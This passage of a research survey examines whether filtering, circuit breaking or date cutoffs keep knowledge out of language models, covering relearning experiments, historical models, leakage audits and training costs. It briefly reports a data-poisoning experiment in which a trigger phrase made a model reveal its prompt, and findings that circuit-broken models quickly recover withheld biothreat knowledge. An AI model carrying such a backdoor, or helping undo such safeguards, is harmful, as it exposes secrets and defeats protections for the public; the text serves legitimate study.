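The most convincing test for hidden knowledge is to train a model further on text that doesn't contain the answers. O'Brien and colleagues did this with ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of biological threats, but the filtered models didn't improve. If the circuit-broken models had learned the answers from the articles, the filtered models should have learned them too, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

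The researchers then trained the models on papers about the subject, in two passes totaling about 300 million tokens. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved but were still below that level at the end. They would therefore need more than 300 million tokens to reach it, at least with this text and these training settings.

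These papers included the sources of the test questions, so the models read many of the answers during this training. They still did worse than the unfiltered model, probably because they read each paper only twice. The experiments with planted facts suggest that models often need many more exposures to a fact, in varied wording, before they can answer questions about it. The large amount of training needed for relearning fits with the knowledge being absent, but it also reflects how slowly models learn from a few exposures.

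Researchers could control for this by planting invented facts in the same training text, with the same number of exposures. If a filtered model learns the withheld facts no faster than the invented ones, it probably had no head start. If it learns the withheld facts faster, it may have retained traces of them, or its earlier training text may have included premises that make them easier to learn.

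Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtered models could relearn from far less text. Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to withhold medicine, in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter removed the documents that were most medical, up to 20% of the corpus. They then trained the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until they could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model could. The largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel. About 3,000 times as much text had failed to restore the *Deep Ignorance* models.

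The two results aren't comparable, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary, structure and way of reporting statistics, without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model that set the target had trained on educational web pages, with no extra training on PubMed, so a filtered model could make up for missing knowledge by learning the style. *Deep Ignorance* instead tested whether the models could answer questions about the filtered subject.

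Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make relearning harder, using a method they call suppression. Every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model then needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
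| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

Suppression became much more effective as the models grew, even though the largest one used a weaker setting. But the researchers pretrained each model only once, and 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

How much training a model needs to relearn medicine depends on both how much it is missing and how easily it learns, and the experiment can't separate the two. Suppression may have removed some medical knowledge that the filter missed. It may also have left the model in a state from which medical text is harder to learn. The result therefore doesn't show that the largest suppressed model knew 20 times less medicine than the filtered one.

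A suppressed model is also a poor choice for testing derivation. Its training pushed it away from text that may state the correct answer, so it could fail even if it had all the premises. Data filtering alone doesn't cause this problem.

### What is public

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models:

- one unfiltered model
- five filtered models, with different combinations of filters in pretraining and annealing
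- four models saved at the end of pretraining, before annealing
- six models with circuit breaking, some of which also had adversarial training
- two filtered models from the failed misinformation experiment

Most of the models come with earlier checkpoints. The pretraining and annealing data and the filtering code are also public. As a precaution, the researchers withheld the documents that the filters removed.

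Outsiders should be careful about which filtered model they download. Besides the paper's "weak filter" model, one model uses the weak filter in both pretraining and annealing. Another, the "extra weak" version, was filtered by deleting a document only if the classifier scored it above 50%, which removed just 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

The researchers hope others will use the suite to test unlearning methods, try new attacks and study what ignorance looks like inside a model. The suite could help with a problem that Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They wanted to tell from a model's internal activations whether it knows a concept. They write that the ideal check would be a model trained from scratch without that concept, but they consider this prohibitively expensive and inaccessible.

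Researchers compared questions about Harry Potter, which language models have learned well, with questions about invented authors, whom no model could have learned about. For each question, they measured how removing the character's or author's name changed the model's activations. The changes pointed in similar directions across the Harry Potter questions but in scattered directions across the questions about invented authors. The best measures separated the two sets of questions in all ten models tested.

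However, the two sets of questions differ in how familiar the names are, as well as in whether the model knows the answers. Harry Potter is famous and his name is common in training data, so the measures might partly detect familiar names. Peleg and colleagues added Star Wars as another known subject, but it is also famous.

With matched models, researchers could keep the questions the same and change only the training data. Nobody has shown that the filters used for the *Deep Ignorance* models removed every relevant document, but the models would still be a useful second check on a measure that works with invented authors.

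### Are these models suitable for testing derivation?

The suite's main advantage is that the filtered and unfiltered models are matched. The models saved before annealing are also useful because an outsider could plant premises in the public annealing data and repeat only the last 9% of training. This would create a "premises only" arm in a model trained mostly on ordinary text, which most of the experiments in the previous section lacked.

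The biggest problem is that the models are weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP questions correctly, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size, scores 67.3% on the same questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4%. If a filtered model fails to derive an answer, a stronger model trained on the same data might still succeed.

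The models also have no separate instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. They can answer short questions, because the annealing data included many examples, but they may not be able to write a long chain of reasoning. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, and by Balesni and colleagues, found that models combined facts far better when they could write down the steps. The *Deep Ignorance* tests require an immediate answer, so a model is unlikely to derive it even when it has every premise. Outsiders could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same instruction tuning, but they would have to keep the withheld subject out of the tuning data.

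Another obstacle is that many WMDP questions ask about the results of particular experiments, which often can't be deduced from general principles. The benchmark also doesn't list the premises needed to answer each question, so researchers can't check whether the filter removed them.

Many of the premises probably didn't survive the filtering. Most of the documents removed from the annealing data were scientific papers, including a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells in people with hepatitis B. The extra-weak filter should have kept more of the premises, so the model trained with it is more interesting for studying derivation, but that filter is also more likely to have kept some of the answers.

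A better test would check each fact separately. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, did something close to this while developing a new way to remove knowledge from a model. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also trained a model without the articles whose facts they wanted to remove. They then looked at facts that appeared in only one article and measured

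truth ratio = probability of the correct answer ÷ average probability of plausible wrong answers

with an adjustment for the length of each answer. If the ratio was below 1 in the model that hadn't trained on the article, they called the fact "unique". If it was above 1, they called it "inferred", since the model could apparently work it out from other articles.

The facts labeled "inferred" are only candidates for derivation. A model with no relevant knowledge would score above 1 on some facts by luck, because the correct answer only has to be more probable than the average wrong one. The researchers used software that compares meanings to check whether a fact appeared in other articles, and it may have missed some paraphrases. To show that the model derived a fact, they would also need to identify the premises and withhold them in another training run.

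Outsiders could try a similar test on the *Deep Ignorance* models, using harmless pages that the filters deleted by mistake. They could ask a filtered model what happened to the basketball tournament planned for March 2020. The model might infer that the tournament was cancelled because of the pandemic, even if its training data never mentioned that tournament. They would have to search the remaining data for other pages that mention the cancellation, and ask about tournaments in other years to check that the model doesn't always give the same answer. They would also need many more examples than the few deleted pages printed in the paper, but the full set of removed documents isn't public.

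## Can models trained only on old text derive later discoveries?

Researchers can also withhold knowledge by date. If they train a model only on text published before a certain year, the corpus contains no later discoveries. They don't need the term lists or subject classifiers that topic filtering requires, and the corpus keeps any premises for those discoveries that were published before the cutoff. The filters for the *Deep Ignorance* models probably deleted many premises along with the answers, whereas a corpus that ends in 1911 still includes the physics published in 1910. Researchers can then test the model on questions that scientists answered after the cutoff, though some of those answers required new experiments.

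### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats the question without giving a source. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "AGI Einstein test" and cites a 2025 *TIME* article by Billy Perrigo.

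General relativity is a good target in that Einstein worked it out mostly from general principles and known facts. This makes it closer to a systematic fact than to an arbitrary one, and nobody would write down its equations by luck. But a model may not have learned the premises it needs. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, in German, and the literature on it was still small by 1911. The largest historical models train mainly on English, and Gaber and colleagues found that facts barely carry over from one language to another, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A failure would therefore mean little unless the model could answer questions about special relativity or had translations of the key papers in its prompt.

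### Talkie and its modern twin

As far as its developers knew, talkie was the largest model of this kind in April 2026, with 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

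On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin on average. The gap was widest on tests of knowledge, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from the many mistakes software made in transcribing scans of the old pages. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription errors may therefore cause a historical model to miss a premise that its corpus contains.

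The two models aren't matched in the sense used for controlled runs. Their training texts differ throughout, including in subject, style and number of spelling mistakes, so the gap between the models can't show the effect of withholding any particular discovery. Two models trained on the same archive with different cutoffs, say 1910 and 1920, would be a much better pair. Ranke-4B, another family of historical models, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and might allow such comparisons.

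The choice of questions can reverse the result. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and checked whether each model gave the highest probability to the right answer. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie's base model was right 44.0% of the time and its twin 34.1%. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the scores were 39.5% and 18.2%. Some of talkie's lead may come from having memorised the source texts. Many of those texts come from Institutional Books, a collection of scanned library books, and talkie's developers drew on the work of the organisation behind it. Underwood and colleagues found no signs of memorisation in four modern models, which did not include talkie.

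A model's score can also depend on whether the questions are worded in the language of its training period. Luo and colleagues took 2,048 questions about everyday activities from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and rewrote them in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66.2% on the modern wording and 54.0% on the old. Their own historical model improved from 36.2% to 40.0% with the older wording, while Talkie's score hardly changed. Anyone who tests a historical model on relativity should therefore write the questions in the language of its time, because a failure may otherwise reflect only the unfamiliar wording.

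### Learning to program without computers

Python dates from 1991, so a model trained on text from before 1931 shouldn't have seen any. Levine and colleagues gave historical models of several sizes the HumanEval Python exercises, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts per exercise, and one correct attempt counted as success. The historical models did far worse than modern ones of the same architecture, but improved slowly with scale.

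Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting one, the prompt included a cipher function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes the result. It copied the cipher function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood what an inverse function is.

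The model may have derived the minus sign from what it knew about decoding, since people wrote about ciphers and inverse operations long before 1931. But a model that copies a function imperfectly will sometimes change a sign by accident, and this one needed to do so only once in 100 attempts. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same exercise under a name unrelated to decoding. If the minus sign appeared just as often, it would be a copying error. Even if the model did derive the sign, it relied largely on premises in the prompt.

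### Are later events a surprise?

Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie predicts descriptions of historical events. They took nearly 5,000 from the "On This Day" feature in the *New York Times* and calculated

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A model that gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁰ scores 1.6 bits per byte. A higher score means the model assigned the text a lower probability per byte. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

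The descriptions became more surprising after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then the curve levelled off. We would expect a gradual rise if the model could partly anticipate the near future. We would also expect one if the model had some leaked knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s, as talkie does, or if the language slowly acquired new words, so the curve can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

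Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and scored each event's description together with a sentence giving the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff | Ratio |
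|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Each row divides the events at that model's own cutoff. An event from 1920 counts as "after" for TypewriterLM and "before" for talkie, so the rows average over different events. The ratios therefore can't be used to rank how well the models keep to their cutoffs, even though talkie's is higher than TypewriterLM's. Only 38 events fall after the cutoff for Llama, a modern model, so its scores by decade are a more useful comparison. They stay roughly flat across the period, so descriptions of later events aren't harder to predict in general.

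TimeCapsuleLLM's results show that the ratio measures more than missing knowledge of events. In a separate test, the model produced almost no correct statements about events from any period, yet it still assigned lower probability to descriptions of later events than to those of earlier ones. New vocabulary probably explains much of that difference.

Most of these events are also poor tests of whether a model can derive discoveries, because they're arbitrary. A list of later scientific results, sorted by whether their premises were already in print, would be more informative.

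### How later knowledge gets in

A date cutoff is only as reliable as the dates assigned to the texts. Libraries and archives catalogue old material for readers, who can usually see when a book has a modern introduction, but a language model trains on everything in the file, including that introduction.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to periodicals. Their largest source records one date for each item, and for a series this can be the year it began. TypewriterLM stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, apparently from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which has appeared since 1789.

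Old books can also contain new text. Levine and colleagues mention later introductions and footnotes, and scans often include library stamps or notices from whoever digitised them. A translation can be much newer than the original work. Transcription can also add modern facts, because the newest software uses language models to read scanned pages, and Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts things that aren't on the page.

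Talkie's developers built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but some got through. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The model is free to download, but Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, was still hoping for the release of its training data. Without that data, outsiders can't search for the documents that contained this information.

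Luo and colleagues tried to measure leakage by asking models about 1,744 events. Each question described the event, and a modern model judged whether the answer added correct information. Under the looser of two criteria, the conversational version of talkie succeeded on 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%.

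These low rates are less reassuring than they look, because the models also fail on most or many of the events they should know. If a model is as likely to learn a leaked event as an ordinary one, the share of later events that leaked is roughly its rate on later events divided by its rate on events it should know, which gives about 2% for talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. Leaked events probably have less coverage than ordinary ones, which would make this rough estimate too low, but the generous criterion also credits details that a model guessed or worked out from the description, which would make it too high.

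Even a small leak of later text could invalidate the relativity test. Twentieth-century authors often discussed relativity, and a single physics lecture from 1925 could contain the whole answer. Researchers would need to search the corpus specifically for the theory's ideas and equations as well as its name.

### Checking the cutoff with unused words

The most careful audit comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a smaller Polish-language project whose training text ends in 1918. Its corpus has about 3.1 billion words, mostly from scanned periodicals, and the largest of its three models has 349 million parameters.

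Kocur searched for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for copyright notices and for dates after 1918. The matches required judgement because older documents could contain them too. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan agreement from 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia. The audit and the removal of duplicates together excluded 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text by size.

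The filtering still missed some later text. One source classifies works by literary period, not by translation date, so 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s stayed in the corpus. Kocur estimates that later text from this source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. Even the lower figure is about 2.7 million tokens, though a model would probably learn little physics from Proust.

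To check the finished models, Kocur wrote sentences containing 14 modern terms and 14 terms from the period. He compared the models' results, in bits per byte, with those of Bielik, a modern Polish model.

| | Period terms | Modern terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical model (349 million parameters) | 0.886 | 3.947 | 3.061 |
| Bielik (1.6 billion parameters) | 1.390 | 1.263 | −0.127 |

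The historical model's surprisal was far higher for the modern terms, but Bielik's wasn't. The models' ranking also reverses between the columns, so the result can't be explained only by one model being better at Polish.

However, Kocur had taken the modern terms from the filter. It had deleted documents containing some of these words, so the words would be surprising even if plenty of other modern text remained. He therefore repeated the test with 14 modern words that the filter did not use, including the Polish for penicillin, radar, helicopter and laser. The historical model scored 3.997 on these, almost the same as before. If much modern text had escaped the filter, it should have contained some of these words and made them more predictable.

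This check takes little effort and other projects could copy it, but it detects vocabulary and can miss ideas. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. A leaked explanation of gravity as the curvature of space could go undetected for the same reason.

The model appears not to know about the fall of the Berlin Wall. When prompted about it, the model wrote that it happened in 1896, when a building collapsed and killed a crown prince.

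### Later training and GPT-1900

Instruction tuning on modern examples would reintroduce much of what a date cutoff removes. Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie on question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern Claude model to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influences talkie's behaviour, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the process.

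Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an answer in their training examples, apart from common function words, to appear in a passage from before 1913. A modern model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and TypewriterLM learned to write the rest. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a historical model whose training used answers that a modern model wrote freely.

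GPT-1900 comes closest to attempting the relativity test. Its developer trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens described as text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, describes further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is adjusted to favor the ones that score well. The prompts gave evidence about the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay, and the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for it. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

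The score is weak evidence that the model derived modern physics from old text, because it had help at almost every stage:

- The standard base model had read some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for a stricter version.
- The conversational model that served as the foundation for the physics models had extra pretraining on physics texts from before 1905, as described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, which was the key to blackbody radiation, so those texts may state part of the answer.
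- The prompts supplied the crucial experiments and pointed to the conflict with existing theory. Noticing such a conflict is a large part of a discovery.
- Reinforcement learning favoured some explanations over others, and a scoring rule written today can pass on modern knowledge.

The base model's weak general ability is another reason for doubt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, Luo and colleagues measured its accuracy at 23.9%, about what random guessing would give. The questions' modern wording may have lowered the score, and the extra physics training may have improved the model, but a model at this level is unlikely to discover quantum theory.

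The stricter version starts from a base model trained only on text from before 1900 and continues training it on physics texts from the same period, which deals with the first two problems. To address the others, the developer could leave one phenomenon out of the reinforcement learning. The result would be much more convincing if a model whose reinforcement learning covered only blackbody radiation and radioactivity then explained the photoelectric effect. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, is the same size and has a cutoff five years later, but it trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so the two aren't a matched pair either.

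### Facts seen once and later results

In a more controlled study, Uzunoglu and colleagues concluded that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data determines how many later discoveries a model can make.

The reasoning starts from a statistical result. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a corpus estimates how much of the subject the corpus has missed. A calibrated model should give about that much probability to statements it has never read, which must include any discovery.

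Kalai and Vempala, whose lower bound on false statements uses the same estimate, assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which leaves practically no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace this assumption with a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

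expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (m + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

Here m is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N, the number of training documents, and c is the model's calibration error. The probability that a model assigns to discoveries can't exceed the sum of m and allowances for poor calibration and sampling error, multiplied by the highest chance that any frontier candidate is true.

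In an invented example with β = 0.5, c = 0.05, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.035. The limit is then about 14% if 20% of the facts appear once, and about 4% if none do.

The proof assumes that each document makes a single statement, that the training data contains no false statements, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that when statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, no group mixes frontier candidates with training statements. Real scientific text breaks at least the first two assumptions, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. The formula gives only an upper bound, so a model could fall far below it. The paper also proves a lower bound, which shrinks as more of the model's guesses fall outside the frontier.

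The experiments used two existing models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, fine-tuned in two stages. The first stage taught direct answers, and the second added reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. The share of items seen once varied from 0% to 100% in both stages, while pretraining stayed the same.

In materials science, the models trained on the November 2024 version of a database and had to name materials added to it by September 2025. Each question gave the chemical elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms, but not which element was at each position. "Seen once" referred to a combination of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide, which both contain only hydrogen and oxygen, counted as one item. In genomics, the models had to find the single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

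In both fields and for both models, recovery rose with the share of items seen once. The table shows the percentage of materials that gpt-oss-20b named correctly in at least one of 16 attempts after the second stage.

| | 0% seen once | 50% seen once | 100% seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| With atom positions | 21.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Without atom positions | 13.9 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

The gain of about 6.5 points is well beyond chance, but most of it came in the upper half of the range. The model already recovered a fifth of the materials when it had seen no combinations exactly once. The relationship disappeared when the researchers repeated the second stage's training data three or five times. They had predicted that it would weaken, because repetition made the models less well calibrated.

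Recovery could also be higher because data with more element combinations that appear only once is more varied. To test this, the researchers fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 in a training set of 10,000 examples, and recovery still rose with the share of examples whose combination appeared once. But as that share rose from zero to 40%, the repeated combinations went from 5,000 with two examples each to 1,000 with six each, and a model might learn more from seeing several materials made of the same elements.

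These recoveries are modest derivations. Given only the list of elements, the best-trained model still named 13.9% of the materials, half its score with all the information, so many of the formulas must be fairly easy to guess in 16 attempts. A formula new to the database may also have appeared in print earlier and could have been in the pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, however, both models assigned lower probability to the test materials than to the training materials, which makes prior exposure less likely as a general explanation.

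As in the other fine-tuning experiments, nobody knows which premises came from pretraining. The ceiling also applies to all discoveries together, so it doesn't show whether a model could derive a particular one, such as general relativity.

The study suggests a problem with scoring such a test. On held-out materials from the 2024 database, correct new formulas and false ones both increased as the share of items seen once rose. A historical model that can propose a new theory of gravity will probably propose many wrong ones too. A physicist today could pick the right theory out of a hundred, but only by using knowledge from after 1911. A fair test would count every attempt, or make the model choose one theory using only the evidence available at the time.

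## What do the runs cost?

Training more models would settle many of the open questions, but each model costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing time. Researchers can save money by putting several experiments into one run or by repeating only part of the training. Both methods are better suited to studying recall than derivation.

### Estimating the cost of one run

The standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

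operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how its weights should change. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, so each one needed about

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Suppose the researchers rent H100s, Nvidia GPUs with a theoretical maximum of 989 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the run takes about 15,900 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, it costs about $40,000.

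O'Brien and colleagues calculate from their measured speed that a run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 GPUs. This closely matches the estimate here partly by luck, because their GPUs ran faster than assumed (56% of the maximum) but also did more operations per parameter per token (about 8.3 instead of 6). Most of the extra operations came from discarding intermediate results to save memory and recalculating them later.

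The next table applies the same assumptions to other runs. The *Hubble* models used A100s, an older GPU with about a third of the H100's maximum speed.

| Run | Operations | Estimated GPU-hours | Actual GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,900 (H100) | 15,632 |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²² | 55,400 (A100) | about 38,100 |
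| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 11,100 (A100) | 7,620 |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,300 (H100) | 2,880 |

The 38,100 figure is five times the one reported for the shorter run, because Wei and colleagues don't give a figure for the longer run. The 2,880 GPU-hours come from running eight GPUs for 15 days. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to decide whether an experiment fits a budget.

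Frontier models cost far more to train. Their developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, but published estimates go up to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 22,000 times as much as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. At the same cost per operation, that would be about $860 million. A controlled experiment at this scale would require a second model, trained on the same data except for the documents under study, and the developer would have little other use for it.

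### What else a project pays for

Filtering adds little computation. For the most compute-intensive version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues put it at 0.83% of the operations used in training, counting all the GPU work needed to build and apply the filter. About half of that went to having a language model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would have more varied examples to learn from. Running the finished classifier over the corpus took about 0.25% of the operations used in training.

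However, counting operations understates the GPU time that filtering took. The filtering pass ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the time needed to train one model, and as much as Bordt and Pawelczyk used for their entire run. The GPUs must have run far below full speed, possibly because they were waiting for the keyword search, which runs on CPUs. Still, researchers need to filter a corpus only once, however many models they train on it. Filtering time depends on the size of the corpus, so it also becomes a smaller share of total GPU time as models get larger.

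Failed and preliminary runs can cost much more than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. Judging by the models they released, they needed four full pretraining runs and eight annealing runs, which would have taken about 68,000 GPU-hours and cost $170,000 at $2.50 an hour. They may have paid a higher hourly price, but tests, discarded runs and idle machines probably explain some of the difference.

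Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 A100-hours in total. Extrapolating from the two run times they report gives roughly 126,000 A100-hours for the models they describe. Researchers planning a similar project should therefore expect to use considerably more computing time than their final models require.

Repeated runs are the other large expense. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even runs on identical data can give different results, so each arm ideally needs several models. The crossed design, with four arms and three models per arm, would need 12 runs. At the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, those runs would take about 188,000 GPU-hours and cost about $470,000.

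### How many comparisons does a run contain?

Whether researchers need repeated runs depends on what they are comparing. Suppose they invent 800 bridges and plant the premises about the opening year for a random half of them. The finished model gives the right year for 12% of the bridges with premises and 5% of those without. The standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is

100 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 2.0

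The 7-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers trained only one model. If that model were unusually good at guessing years, its scores would rise for both groups and the gap would stay about the same.

Now suppose the researchers remove all of biology from one arm and compare the two models on biology questions. Thousands of questions can't make up for having only one pair of models, because anything unusual about either model affects all of its answers. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with k pairs of runs the standard error of the difference is at least

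1.5 × √(2 / k)

This is 2.1 points for one pair, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. With four pairs it is 1.1 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing. But four pairs require training eight models, which would cost about $310,000 at the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. With only one pair, researchers also can't measure how much the scores vary between runs.

Researchers can get many comparisons from withheld facts too, if the facts are small and unrelated. They could list 1,000 obscure towns, pick 500 at random, and remove any text that states which country those 500 are in from the training data. They can't do this with a whole subject, because a model either trains on it or doesn't.

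Wei and colleagues used a similar calculation to decide how many texts to plant. They aimed for more than 1,000 texts with no copies and more than 1,000 with one copy. When the score is near 50%, a group of 1,000 texts gives a standard error of 1.6 points. They needed far fewer texts with 256 copies, because a model answers almost all questions about them correctly. When the score is 98%, a group of 100 texts gives a standard error of 1.4 points.

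However, testing many facts in one run does not replace training many models. In the bridge example, the researchers can be confident that this model combined premises, but a model trained from different starting weights might never learn to. Training several models matters more for studying derivation than recall. Larger models memorise repeated text quite reliably, but the ability to combine stored facts appears in some experiments and not in others, for reasons nobody fully understands.

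### Ten experiments in one run

Unrelated experiments can also share a run. Bordt and Pawelczyk conducted ten experiments while training their 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the ones on planted facts and verbatim completion described earlier.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Question or result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | How much text does a model need to learn an invented fact? |
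| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Practice on synthetic problems helped, even slightly on problems with more steps than any in training |
| Benchmark contamination* | 106 million | Planting test answers four times raised scores by about 1 point, and 144 times by 19 points |
| Memorisation patterns* | 246 million | The model memorised secrets made of rare tokens most easily |
| Verbatim completion* | 1.1 billion | The model completed passages whose exact copies the researchers had removed |
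| Watermarks | 210 million | Noise added to the model's inputs left a detectable trace of the text it trained on |
| Poisoning* | 235 million | A trigger phrase made the model reveal its prompt |
| Forgetting* | 19 million | The model became better at predicting a batch of text just after training on it, then gradually forgot much of it |
| News articles | 152 million | Material for later research on unlearning, with no results reported |
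| Ordinary replacements | 1.5 billion | Ordinary text swapped for other ordinary text, with no results reported |

The five experiments marked with an asterisk repeated earlier studies, and all reproduced the original findings. This is good evidence that sharing a run does not hide a strong effect. It is weaker evidence that sharing leaves the size of an effect unchanged, because the researchers checked for the same general pattern and did not expect a different model to produce the same numbers.

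Bordt and Pawelczyk also saved money on the control arm. OLMo 2's developers had published the original model at many stages of training, so only the last 10,000 of its 100,000 steps had to be repeated to give both models the same gradual reduction in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end. The total was about 3,200 GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that is $8,000, or roughly $800 per experiment, compared with $7,200 for a separate run.

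The experiments had little effect on the model's general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments left alone, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original, a difference that could be chance. The researchers changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data, but most of those changes came from the verbatim and replacement experiments, which swapped ordinary text for other ordinary text. The other eight experiments changed only about 0.6% of the data, so the result doesn't show that a model could be trained on 1.8% unusual text without harm. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models became noticeably worse when repeated text made up more than 3% of the corpus.

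### Testing whether experiments interfere

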